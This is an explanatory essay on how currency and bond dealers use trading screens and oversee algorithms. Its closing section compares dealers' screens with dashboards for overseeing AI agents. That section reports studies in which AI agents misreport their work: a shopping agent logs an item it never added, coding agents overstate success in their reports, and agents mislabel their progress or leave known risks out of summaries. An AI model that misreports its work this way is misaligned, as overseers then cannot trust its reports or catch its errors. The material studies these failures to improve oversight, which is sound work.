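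The room's manager tried to make such exchanges easy. He did not let traders stack their monitors, because the stacks would block their view of one another, and he moved each trader to a new seat about every six months because people who sit together talk. But he seated the four traders who ran automated programs apart from one another, since their programs might grow alike and all lose money at once. One of the four had colored squares on his screen that showed whether his orders were getting through. He said he might switch his program off if he heard "screams of agony" around him, even when the squares were green.

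Research on other workplaces suggests the same. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger knew of only one earlier study of finance in this kind of detail, by Christian Heath and colleagues in 1994. It examined how share dealers at a securities house in the City of London combined their own work with work they did together. *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) reviews many related studies. In the control rooms of the London Underground, a controller rescheduling trains talks through the changes aloud so that colleagues can follow them while doing something else. Without this, the colleagues could not make sense of the displays in front of them. At an airport, staff in different jobs watch the same camera picture and draw different but compatible conclusions from it.

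Beunza and Stark write that Knorr Cetina and Bruegger dismiss the physical setting. This is unfair, because Knorr Cetina and Bruegger described dealers listening for one another's groans and catching one another's moods. A better answer to Beunza and Stark's objection is that the desks were interpreting something they shared. The merger desk derived its 90 percent figure from two prices that anyone could look up, and its traders could profit from that figure only by dealing at those prices.

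The kind of trading matters as well. A spot dealer follows one currency pair from second to second. An arbitrage trader may follow a merger for months and needs to know about several markets at once, so he has more to gain from the traders sitting near him. Even in the spot market, dealers who had changed floors told Knorr Cetina and Bruegger that local knowledge was one of the few things that differed from floor to floor.

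International Securities made much higher profits than usual for the industry, and Beunza and Stark think the layout and management of its trading room helped. A single case can't establish that, because the bank may simply have hired better traders. The manager also had an obvious interest in believing that his own seating plan worked.

A comparison of 756 professional traders in eight European countries is a broader test of whether location matters when traders share a screen. All of them had equal access to Xetra, the German electronic system for trading shares, yet those in foreign cities where people did not speak German made considerably less money. On accounts with more than 100 trades, the shortfall averaged 1.2 million marks a quarter. Traders in Frankfurt did no better than others, so being in a financial center does not seem to explain the difference. Perhaps German speakers followed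 the local news more closely or had useful contacts in the companies.

### Intraday traders and everyone else

The Zurich trader who called the market a greater being watched it all day and made or lost money on every move. Someone who values companies for a living relates to the same prices differently. For *Technology and (Post-)Sociality in the Financial Market*, Langenohl and Schmidt-Beck (2007) interviewed other professionals, including asset managers and financial analysts, to check Knorr Cetina and Bruegger's ideas.

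The intraday traders Langenohl and Schmidt-Beck spoke to, who open and close positions within a day, described an intimate, almost social relationship with the market. Equity analysts kept more distance. The technology mattered to them mostly because it spread information to everyone in real time. The researchers conclude that what the technology means to people, and how they use it, depends on their place in the market.

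Knorr Cetina and Bruegger could accept nearly all of this. They limited their account to what they call "cambist" markets, in which people trade for the sake of trading and neither make nor use the thing they trade. They singled out the individual trader, who takes a view and carries a position, as the person who keeps these markets moving. An analyst carries no position and can be wrong about a share for months before finding out.

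The difference between jobs may be less clear-cut than the interviews by Langenohl and Schmidt-Beck suggest. Blomberg found that 20 equity analysts gave quite different accounts of work that would look almost the same to an outsider, so you can't tell from a job title how someone understands the market. Lange and Scheve (2020) interviewed and observed day traders and fund managers in Germany, and report that emotions were essential to how they arrived at valuations. Fund managers usually hold investments for much longer than day traders. If they too have feelings about the market, those feelings may depend more on holding a position than on watching it by the second.

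Traders can also lose their close tie to the market while their job stays the same. Souleles's *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?* describes market makers discussing how to price options on Tesla shares. They quote prices to buy and sell for a living, as the Zurich dealers did, but automation has left them estranged from the market they work in. The closeness that Knorr Cetina and Bruegger recorded may belong to a period when a person could still keep up with most of what appeared on the screen.

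This objection barely weakens the claim that the market is on the screen, because an analyst and a dealer can feel quite differently about a price and still both find it there. But it does show that Knorr Cetina's dealers were describing the market as dealers see it, and that the research department upstairs would have described a different one.

### Who sees more

Dealers at big banks have always known things that the shared screens leave out. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger cite central bank figures showing that 63 percent of currency deals in 1998 were between dealers. In the other 37 percent, a dealer traded with someone else, such as a fund or a company, and usually only his bank knew about the order. Large investors had open telephone lines to the biggest bank in the Zurich study. A dealer there could see everything a dealer at a small bank saw on the electronic broker, and he also heard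 what those investors wanted before their orders affected the price.

Other traders seem to have taken this advantage seriously. In the Moscow exchange records, small traders changed direction after learning that they had dealt with a large one. The chat-room groups extended the advantage by pooling several banks' private views.

Even people who pay for the same data may receive it at different times. A trader at International Securities told Beunza and Stark that a fault at Reuters once delayed share prices at some other banks while the market was rising fast. Futures prices still arrived on time. Suppose the shares in an index are really at 1,009 points and the future is at 1,010. A delayed screen still shows the shares at 1,004, so they look six points cheaper than the future. A trader who buys them because of that gap pays 1,009.

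The rival bank kept buying in this way, and the traders at International Securities kept selling. The traders made 2 million dollars in an hour before the rival bank realized what was happening.

After that, it is hard to say simply that the market is on the screen. The rival's traders had full screens of genuine prices, but those prices were out of date, and the exchange matched their orders against prices in its own computers that they could not see. EBS works the same way, so a dealer's click there can come too late. It would be more accurate to say that the market is in the system that matches the orders, and that each screen shows a slightly late and incomplete copy of it. In the 1990s a dealer could usually ignore the difference, because the copy was good enough for a human to trade on.

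Firms with fast computers cannot ignore transmission delays. *Markets in milliseconds* describes a 300-million-dollar transatlantic cable that would let London and New York communicate 2.6 milliseconds faster. A human dealer reading a screen could not notice the improvement, and suffers more from missing data, as Lazard's partners did in 1987 when the brokers denied them access to the brokers' screens.

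Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe a view of the market shared among dealers, not by everyone in the world. They call the currency market a "global exclusive system" that links a few financial centers in the main time zones. It was open to institutions, whose deals started at several hundred thousand dollars and could exceed 100 million. A customer outside it saw much less. Within it, dealers at different banks had the same best prices and headlines, and could assume that others had them too. This was enough for them to coordinate, but each dealer also knew things that others didn't, and could often make money from them.

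### Which markets fit the claim

The Zurich evidence comes from traders of currencies and currency options, none of whom dealt in bonds. Nearly all of them were men. None was older than 33, and Knorr Cetina and Bruegger knew of no worldwide statistics that would show whether this was typical. So the study can show how dealers at a few large banks worked with their screens in the late 1990s, and it is good evidence that dealers at similar banks worked in much the same way.

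Whether a bond market is on the screen depends on the type of bond. A trader on the merger desk at International Securities complained that the market in convertible bonds was "not organized". No single screen showed the prices, so he relied on sitting near the colleagues who traded the bonds. The other markets described earlier also differ in whether they are on the screen.

| Market | Where a dealer found a price he could trade at | Is the market on the screen? |
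| --- | --- | --- |
| German bond futures, 2000 | The exchange's electronic order book | Yes, for practical purposes |
| Latest US government bonds, 2005 | Almost always one of two electronic platforms | Yes, but on two competing screens |
| Major currencies, late 1990s | Mostly the electronic broker, otherwise another dealer | Mostly, with private conversations beside it |
| Older US government bonds, 2005 | Largely human brokers, who negotiated the details | Only partly |
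| Convertible bonds, about 2000 | Other dealers | No |
| US corporate bonds before 2002 | Dealers, usually by telephone | No |

Someone who bought a corporate bond by telephone in 2001 was in a market, but no display collected its prices. The market depended on dealers' relationships with customers and one another. A bond like that may trade once in several weeks, so a screen would show dealers a list of old prices and give them very little to respond to. Bund futures, by contrast, trade constantly in a few identical contracts. Knorr Cetina's account depends on that kind of market, where enough people trade the same thing often enough to keep a shared price up to date.

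A weaker version of the claim holds. In heavily traded currencies and bond futures, an electronic system came to hold the prices at which people could trade, and dealers in many cities adjusted to what they saw of it. They had no other market that was more real to check it against. But their screens differed in speed and detail, they learned some of the most valuable facts from clients and friends, and they often needed a colleague across the room to help interpret what they saw.

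## What do dealers watch now that algorithms do much of the trading?

In 1996 a dealer in Zurich read a price request, typed a quote and waited for the answer. At a large bank today, a program often does all of this while the dealer watches it. His screens still show prices and news, but also what the bank's software is quoting, how much it has bought, and whether it is within its limits. How far this change has gone depends on what he trades.

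### How much of the trading is automatic

Currency turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, according to the BIS's *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025). That is 27 percent more than in April 2022 and over six times the 1998 figure. The month was unusual because the United States had announced new tariffs and investors rushed to protect themselves against a falling dollar. The BIS estimates this added about $1.5 trillion a day.

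Trading does not seem to have fallen back since. *FX Volume Rises Again* (The Full FX, 2026) adds up surveys from seven countries and territories for April 2026 and gets a total of $9.146 trillion a day, including $1.38 trillion from the US survey (Foreign Exchange Committee, 2026). If those seven kept their share of the market, the worldwide figure would be above $11 trillion a day.

The BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) reports that electronic trading made up 59 percent of currency turnover in April 2025. The share had barely changed in three years, although *A More Electronic FX Market?* (Lambert, 2025) notes that the industry talks constantly about its growth. Dealers traded most of the rest, nearly $4 trillion a day, by voice. They and their customers still prefer to talk when a spot trade is very large or a contract has unusual terms.

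A dealer who clicks a button on EBS makes the decision himself, so electronic trading is not always automatic. *Old school FX traders are being replaced by algos*, a 2024 Bloomberg feature, reports that algorithms handle more than 75 percent of spot currency trading, but gives no source or method for the figure. It is compatible with the BIS's 59 percent because the BIS figure covers every kind of currency contract, including many that programs rarely trade.

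Bond markets vary even more. Eight of the ten biggest traders on BrokerTec in 2015 were high-frequency firms, according to *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?* (MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues, 2020). Those eight traded about $7 trillion of US government bonds in little more than two months. BrokerTec originally paused after each deal so that two human dealers could agree to trade more at the same price. As programs took over, it kept shortening the pause.

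In euro-area and British government bonds, the same researchers found almost no high-frequency trading. Customers there still dealt with a bank they knew, often through a system such as Tradeweb, which replaces phone calls to a few dealers with an on-screen request to the same dealers. ICMA, an association of bond-market firms, reports that 50 percent of European government bond trading by value, and 60 percent of the trades, took place on organized trading venues in 2025. The trades made elsewhere were therefore larger on average, by a factor of

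(0.50 / 0.40) / (0.50 / 0.60) = 1.5.

*Technology, liquidity and infrastructure*, by the technology vendor valantic, cites a research firm's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of trading in European corporate bonds with good credit ratings is electronic. ICMA (2026) reports a little over 6.3 million trades in European corporate bonds in 2025, or about 25,000 each working day. A dealer who covers a few dozen of those bonds can still look at every request that reaches him, unlike a spot currency dealer at a big bank.

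### "Prices stale"

When Kevin Rodgers began dealing currencies, traders wrote their orders on paper and a young man collected them on a trolley. By the time Rodgers left Deutsche Bank, where he had become global head of foreign exchange, software recorded every trade within microseconds, he told eFinancialCareers (2016).

In *Why Aren't They Shouting?*, Rodgers (2016) recalls showing some of the bank's German branch managers around the London trading floor in the summer of 2012. They saw rows of people typing and chatting at normal volume. One visitor, plainly disappointed, asked him why they weren't shouting, which gave the book its title.

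Automation had not gone smoothly. In 2000 Rodgers became joint head of the bank's currency options business, which was building a program to show salespeople option prices so they could quote to customers without shouting across the room. An option's price depends heavily on volatility, so the traders had to type in the market's current estimate of it three or four times in a ten-hour day, but they managed only about once a day. Salespeople who tried the program often got a message saying that the prices were stale and to ask the trading desk.

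Pleading and threats made little difference. Rodgers then allowed the bank's proprietary traders, who speculated with its own money, to deal at any price the program displayed, even a wrong one. Suppose the program offered an option for 100,000 dollars that was now worth 108,000. A proprietary trader could buy it and make 8,000 dollars at the option desk's expense, while the bank as a whole lost nothing. Within a day the option traders were updating the main currencies ten times or more.

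Banks had been just as reluctant to type their rates into Monitor in the 1970s, but a dealer who saw an old price there had to call the bank before he could trade, and might learn of the error then. A program that quotes automatically will keep trading at an old price until somebody corrects it or a check stops it. Rodgers considered switching off the check for stale prices but decided the losses would be too great.

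He tells this story as the manager whose trick worked, and the option traders might tell it differently. Zhivitskaya (2016), in *Book Review*, describes the book as a mixture of personal anecdotes, interviews and news articles. The book is good evidence of how automation came to one large bank, but weaker evidence of what the traders were thinking when they ignored the program.

### A dealing desk today

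In the late 1990s, a currency dealer looked at other people's prices and typed his own. *Industry in flux*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, describes how dealers later streamed prices to clients continuously and used algorithms to manage the resulting positions. Banks differ, but the article and the accounts by the BIS, MacKenzie and Rodgers suggest a desk roughly like the one in the table below. The last column is partly inference, because these sources describe the software more fully than the people who work beside it.

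| On the screen | What the software does | What the dealer can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's own quotes | Updates them and sends them to clients | To widen the spread or stop quoting |
| Clients' requests | Answers the routine ones | What to quote for a large or unusual trade |
| Position | Matches some clients' purchases with others' sales | How much to keep |
| Hedging orders | Trades the remainder with other dealers | To speed up, slow down or take over |
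| Limits | Blocks trades that would exceed them | To reduce the position or ask for more room |
| Warnings | Reports old prices or missing data | Whether the program can safely continue |

In an invented example, a program quotes euros at 1.1000 to 1.1001 dollars. Within fifteen minutes, clients sell the bank 50 million euros and buy 42 million from it. The purchases and sales of 42 million cancel out, so the bank can keep

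(42 + 42) / (50 + 42) = 91 percent

of its clients' trading inside its own books. It is left holding 8 million euros. The program lowers both of its prices slightly, which makes the bank more attractive to clients who want to buy euros and less attractive to those who want to sell. If the position passes 10 million, the program sells the excess on an electronic broker.

A dealer needs to see how much the program has traded as well as the position left over, because that position can look safe even when clients are selling heavily. Suppose clients keep selling until the bank has bought 60 million euros more from them than it has sold to them, and the program has resold 50 million to other dealers. The display shows 10 million, which is within the limit, just as it would if clients had sold only 10 million and then stopped. But if the program resold the 50 million for a pip less than it paid,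 it has already lost 5,000 dollars, and the next client is probably a seller too.

### More trading out of sight

Matching clients' trades inside a bank, which banks call internalization, has become normal. In April 2025 dealers in the main trading centers matched more than 80 percent of their clients' trades this way, according to the BIS's *Non-visible trading and FX liquidity conditions in April 2025* (2025). In the example, other dealers see only the orders that the program sends to the electronic broker, not the 84 million euros that cancelled out.

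Knorr Cetina's shared display now shows less of the market than it did in the 1990s. A dealer at a large bank sees thousands of trades that nobody outside the bank sees, while a dealer at a small bank has to work from whatever reaches the wider market. Large banks always had this advantage, but they once had to pass on more of what they bought, which moved the public price and let everyone else infer that something had happened.

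Less visible trading may also be calmer. The BIS found that the cost of trading rose little in April 2025, even though prices were moving a lot, and that a trade of a given size moved prices less than in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The BIS suggests that internalization helped, because most clients' orders did not affect the public price. This worked while clients wanted to trade in both directions. If nearly all of them had wanted to sell euros, banks would have had few orders to match, and they would all have taken their surplus to the same few electronic brokers at once.

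The visible part of the market is scattered too. Currencies trade on about 90 venues, up from 20 in 2012, according to a count cited in the Bloomberg feature. Many traders therefore use an aggregator, a program that collects prices from several venues and ranks them on one screen. An aggregator is a scopic system built on top of others. Each bank or fund chooses which venues to connect, so two funds can see different markets. If the best bid for euros is 1.10004 on a venue that only one of them uses, the other doesn't see that bid.

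An aggregator can also count the same offer more than once. Suppose a bank wants to sell 5 million euros, and its program offers the full amount on each of three venues. The screen shows 15 million, but as soon as someone buys on one venue, the program cancels the other two offers. People in the market had worried about these disappearing amounts for years, but the BIS saw no sign of a serious problem with them in April 2025.

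A price on the screen may not be final. In currency trading, banks have persuaded some venues to give their programs a "last look", a short time in which to accept or refuse a trade at the price they have shown. In *How Algorithms Interact*, MacKenzie writes that this can last as long as a second. A dealer who clicks on what looks like a firm price must wait to find out whether the bank's program will accept the trade.

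### Taking over from a program

Clients now watch programs too. At BNP Paribas, they can upload a list of currency orders to a system called Rex, which displays a plan for carrying them out. The plan might assign one order to Viper, an algorithm that trades quickly, and another to Chameleon, which trades a large order a little at a time. A third algorithm, Iguana, chooses when to trade within a period the client sets. The client then follows the plan's progress, much as the Citigroup trader in 2022 followed a program selling shares in small pieces.

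NatWest has cut its traders in the main currencies by 70 percent over two decades and hired developers and analysts instead. John Quayle, who runs its algorithmic trading for clients, compares the remaining human role to an airline pilot's, because someone has to be responsible and step in when necessary.

A dealer can't easily take over from a pricing program the way a pilot takes over from an autopilot. When he switches the program off, he usually stops quoting, because he can't type hundreds of prices a minute. A manager at the investment firm BlackRock said at a conference in early 2024 that dealers had turned off algorithms in volatile markets. She assumed they did so because the programs lacked the data to keep up. Some firms had also turned off algorithms in the Treasury market in October 2014.

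On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in five minutes after a fund manager, probably in Kansas City, set an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, each worth about 50,000 dollars. MacKenzie's *Mechanizing the Merc* describes how some trading programs reached limits built into them, while human supervisors switched off others. Either way, the programs tried to sell whatever they held, cancelled their orders and stopped.

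So many orders vanished that some shares traded at prices at which nobody had seriously meant to trade. Accenture fell from around $40 to one cent, and Sotheby's jumped from $34 to $99,999.99. A supervisor who looked only at his own program's losses had good reason to switch it off, but he could not see from his screen how many other supervisors were about to do the same.

### Programs that read one another's orders

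MacKenzie conducted 185 interviews with people who worked in or around automated trading, and *How Algorithms Interact* explains how the programs affect one another. Most of the programs run in no more than fifteen large data centers worldwide, often about 100 meters of cable from the exchange's own computers. When a program sends an order, the exchange adds it to the order book and sends all subscribers a message describing the change. The subscribers' computers use these messages to update their own copies of the book, which other programs use to determine their next action.

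A trader at Perkins Silver also read an order book and acted on it, but he looked at totals. A program may instead weight each order by how likely it is to be genuine. Orders further from the best price have traditionally been more likely to be fake, since a spoofer has time to cancel them. The weights below are MacKenzie's illustration, and the quantities are invented.

| Distance from the best price | Weight | Bid for | Offered |
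| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the best price | 1 | 500 | 250 |
| One step away | 0.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Two steps away | 0.25 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Plain total | | 1,000 | 1,550 |
| Weighted total | | 700 | 650 |

The weighted totals suggest a small rise, although a person who glances at the unweighted totals sees more for sale than buyers want and might expect the price to fall. Real programs use more elaborate calculations and also follow how the book changes over time.

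One of MacKenzie's interviewees had programmed his firm's algorithms to give less weight to one big order than to several small ones that added up to the same amount. The algorithms would treat a sudden increase of 500 contracts as suspect, whereas traders at Perkins Silver took it as a sign that a big player had arrived.

People cannot follow algorithmic trading as it happens. When a bid is out of date, one program tries to cancel it before another can sell to it, and nanoseconds can decide which succeeds, according to an essay in Berfrois. In October 2014, order messages in the Treasury futures market briefly reached 40 in a millisecond. At that rate, 10,000 would arrive in the quarter of a second a person takes to react to a change on the screen. The numbers a dealer sees were correct at some recent moment, but most of the changes between one number and the next never appear.

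People can still spot strange behavior afterwards. Another interviewee's firm noticed that somebody kept enlarging an order at the best price on the Chicago futures exchange. Under the exchange's rules, each increase sent the order to the back of the queue, where no one who wanted to trade would choose to be. The firm suspected a spoofer was doing this to keep the order from being filled. No official had ruled on the accusation when MacKenzie wrote, so the firm may have been wrong.

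MacKenzie acknowledges how indirect this evidence is. He visited a Chicago data center while programs were trading there but saw none of the trading. One interviewee warned him that people can honestly describe what their algorithm does and still be wrong. Most records available to university researchers don't show who sent each order. Ann-Christina Lange, who combined interviews with field observation, also writes that the algorithms seem to interact quite unpredictably, but here too an outside observer has trouble telling an unpredictable program from one that its owners have described badly.

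### Does a scopic system need someone to look at it?

Knorr Cetina's definition of a scopic system includes people responding to what it projects, so an order book that only programs read does not literally qualify. The rest of her description fits it well, since the exchange gathers scattered orders and each program's response changes what the others receive. MacKenzie points out that a human trader's display is usually just a computer file in a form that suits human eyes. Programs use the same information without needing it displayed.

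Coordination from second to second no longer depends on people watching screens. If every monitor on a Zurich trading floor had gone dark for ten seconds in 1996, nobody there could have quoted a price with confidence. Today the bank's programs would keep quoting because they don't use the monitors.

After ten minutes the answer might be different. Somebody has to decide whether a strange price is an error, whether a limit still makes sense, and whether to stop. People also answer for what happens, since a court can convict a trader of spoofing but not his program. Response presence has split into two jobs, with the program replying in time and a person accountable for the reply.

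Knorr Cetina seems comfortable extending her ideas this way. The phrase "the interaction order of algorithms" comes from a talk she gave in 2013 and adapts Goffman's term for face-to-face dealings. When MacKenzie presented his paper at a workshop, she said the notion had a certain "phenomenological adequacy", meaning roughly that it matches how the thing appears to people who deal with it.

It seems clearer, though, to keep "scopic system" for displays that people respond to, because an order book can coordinate programs without displaying anything to people. A dealer's screen is still a scopic system, but much of the market it shows now consists of programs, including some of the dealer's own.

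### Traders who no longer trusted the price

Souleles watched seven market makers at an American firm for four weeks in February and May 2019. He sat with them for nine or ten hours a day and tried to type everything they said, which produced about 1,000 pages of notes. The market makers traded options on shares, not currencies or bonds, so his study can suggest what happens to dealers in automated markets but doesn't show that it has happened to currency dealers.

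The team of seven sat in a horseshoe with their backs to one another, in front of stacked monitors. Jeff, who led the team, had to price options on 40 to 60 companies. One small window showed the "scanner", a program that listed possible trades in rows of plain text. The team talked almost constantly, sometimes about what was on their screens and sometimes about *The Price Is Right*, which was on the television.

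Jeff expected Tesla's shares to fall because he had read about the company's repair delays, its accounting and its chief executive's trouble with the regulator. They stood at around 300 dollars, and a colleague thought they were worth 100. Exasperated, Jeff complained that news didn't affect the stock and that it didn't trade like a real one.

Sometimes the whole market jumped within an hour or two of a politician's remarks. Stock index futures moved first and the shares followed, whatever the traders thought of the individual companies. The traders joked that officials tended to make such remarks on Fridays so that Americans could spend the gains in their retirement accounts on jet skis, and they had "Jetski Friday" T-shirts made.

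Souleles calls this estrangement. The traders' job was to price options, but programs and people they couldn't identify moved the prices for reasons they could only guess at. He blames government policy and the enthusiasm of Tesla's investors as well as automation. The traders still thought they were fairly good at guessing what the people on the other side of the order book would do. Tesla's shares dropped about 40 dollars shortly after the date the team had been watching, so Souleles thinks the bet probably made them money.

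The contrast with Zurich may come partly from what each group wanted from a price. The Zurich spot trader who said that the market's shape was the price action didn't need to know what a dollar should be worth. Jeff had a view of what Tesla should be worth, and the prices on his screen kept differing from it. He might have felt much the same in a market made up entirely of people, but automation seems to have deprived him of a good way to find out why he was wrong.

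### Language models on the desk

Many banks have given their dealers language models, programs that write, summarize and answer questions. FX Markets' *For AI's magic hammer, every problem becomes a nail* reports on a survey of how banks use AI in the front office, where traders and salespeople work. The banks were giving staff general-purpose assistants to make them more productive and leaving more ambitious changes for later. The survey is better evidence than vendors' marketing that dealers have these tools, but it doesn't show that dealers consult them before a trade.

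Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* reports that Commerzbank uses AI to transcribe calls. Much currency trading is still done by voice, so transcripts could put on screen a part of the market that only the person on the phone used to hear. They could also introduce a new kind of mistake. If a client sells 15 million euros and the transcript shows 50 million, a dealer who hedges from the transcript sells 35 million too many. If the euro rises ten pips against the dollar before he notices, he loses 35,000 dollars.

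The same article mentions fully autonomous trading algorithms at ING, though these need not be language models. In 2019 Rodgers told Euromoney that companies made up entirely of self-governing AIs would run currency trading within 20 years, a prediction Euromoney considers prescient. Automated pricing has moved in that direction, but the currency traders Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed at investment firms in 2025 still named strong relationships among the things that set dealers apart, alongside the dominance of algorithms.

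The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes finance as moving toward generative and increasingly autonomous systems. That judgment covers the whole industry, and a bank can use such systems heavily in customer service or compliance while its dealers read the headlines themselves.

When dealers rely on an AI assistant for news, they get its interpretation of a headline before they trade. Suppose a central bank changes one word in its statement and dealers at five banks ask the same model what the change means. If the model's answer is wrong, all five may sell the same currency within a minute, as they might after reading the same false headline.

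## What can dashboards for overseeing AI agents learn from dealers' screens?

Many currency dealers now spend much of the day watching programs trade. People in other jobs have begun to watch AI agents in a similar way. These agents use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. An agent may fix a program or fill a shopping cart while the person who set the task does something else. That person uses an oversight dashboard to follow, approve or stop the work.

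Dealers have had about fifty years to learn how far they can trust a screen. Some of what they learned applies to overseeing AI agents, but one large part does not, because an agent does most of its work off the screen.

### What the overseer sees

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI is a good example of such a dashboard. Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. Once the user accepts the plan, one half of the screen shows a running account of the agent's actions, and the other half shows the web browser it is using. The user can take over the browser at any time. The agent needs permission for actions that can't be undone, such as a payment.

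Programmers often run several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents, who most commonly ran three sessions at a time. Many had improvised ways to monitor their agents with terminal windows and spare monitors. They watched for a spinning icon to stop, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. ParallelPilot, another Microsoft prototype, gives each task a card that is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when the agent needs attention, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

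These two prototypes contain most of what an overseer is likely to meet in 2026.

| On the dashboard | What it shows | Where the content comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent, with the user's changes |
| Progress bar | How many steps are complete | A count of the steps in that plan |
| Status card | "Running", "needs attention" or "completed", with a one-line summary | A language model that reads the session's records |
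| Record of actions | Clicks, commands and results | Software logs, mixed with the agent's explanations |
| Screenshots | The web pages the agent visited | The browser |
| Approval request | An action that is waiting for permission | The agent's proposal |
| Alert | A session that needs the user | The agent's question, or software that detects a problem |

### From approving to watching

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.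 (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Some people interrupted because the agent was slow, so a click on "stop" doesn't show whether the user had noticed a real problem.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers had built. About 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because the company classified the actions with its own model, Claude, which sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 percent, seemed irreversible.

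Long and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people keep up. Sixteen developers each had two 20-minute sessions of six small programming tasks each, one with ParallelPilot and one without. They completed an average of 5.69 tasks with it and 4.19 without, and finished 63 percent more tasks per minute with it. They also agreed more strongly that they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them, rating this 6.19 out of 7 with ParallelPilot and 3.63 without.

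The developers' sense of control rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, which could easily be chance. They also didn't have to review or merge the code in either session. The study is good evidence that status cards help people keep several agents busy, but it did not test whether the cards help anyone catch bad work.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

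An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules by 16 months, six days before they were due to start. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

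An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that repairs an online shop's website probably would not. Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do and leaves the design of the screen to the designer, so a provider could comply without asking a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against requiring such approvals because they would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents and so has an interest in light rules, but its usage figures suggest that many people would switch the approvals off if they could.

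The word "effectively" is the harder part of Article 14 to satisfy, because a dashboard can have a plan, a log and a stop button and still leave its user with a wrong idea of what is happening.

### Who feeds the display?

The prices on an electronic broker come from many dealers, each with money at stake. But much of the information on an AI agent's dashboard comes from the agent being overseen.

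In one study with Magentic-UI, a participant asked for garlic puffs and fries to go with a pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from a session with 12 employees of a large technology company. Mozannar and colleagues seem to describe the same session in another paper, since the tasks and several quotations match, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

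False reports are common in programming too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, the most common fault by far was overstating success.

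The 37 percent figure counts reports, not claims, and a report with one wrong claim can still be mostly right. The wrong claims also don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Yang and colleagues point out that a training process that scores the report without checking the work may reward a confident closing statement.

Agents also misjudge their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message with a tag naming the stage of the task. The researchers worked out the correct stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the test system. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, were right in at least 87 percent of cases before acting and after finishing, but in only 6 to 12 percent while the work was under way.

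Once the researchers had removed extra formatting from its replies, the newer GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time mid-task. But after the task was complete, it was right only 48 percent of the time because it kept naming an earlier stage. An overseer who had learned to correct for the older models' mistakes would have misread the newer one.

A status such as "on track" is therefore like an indicative price on Monitor in the 1970s. People can use it to decide where to look, but nobody is bound by it and it may be out of date. The models that did worst mid-task usually named a stage they had already passed, much as banks left old rates on their pages.

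The word "completed" on an agent's status list can mislead people, as a spoofer's bid for Bund futures could. Anyone who doubted the bid could test it by selling into it, but an overseer who doubts the status can't test it from the list and has to look at the work.

Asking a second agent to check the first is only a partial solution. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors, and their agreement is then little better evidence than agreement among five dealers who have read the same headline. A checker with access to records of the agent's session does better. Yang and colleagues built one using GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 419 reports. It scored 93 percent on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. It could catch a report that contradicted the records, but not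 an error that had left no trace in them.

### What does a summary leave out?

An electronic broker also hides orders, but by a fixed rule, so a dealer knows what kind of information he can't see. A language model summarizing an agent's work selects what to mention anew each time, so the overseer can't know what kind of information is missing.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information gets lost. For 37 programming tasks, they wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. A language model then answered the same questions from different records.

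| What the reader had | Average length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's reports | 6,564 characters | 52.0% |
| Everything that had appeared in the terminal | 25,477 characters | 73.6% |
| The complete record, including the agent's reasoning | — | 92.7% |

In one case, an agent noticed that, with certain settings, a user who changed a password and then visited the site from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out normally. The agent left this out of its reports, so someone who read only those would have had no reason to ask about it.

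The readers in this experiment were models, which don't get bored. A person reading four times as much text might gain less from it. Citigroup's warning window also held far more than the trader read. Designers therefore can't fix a thin summary just by adding the log.

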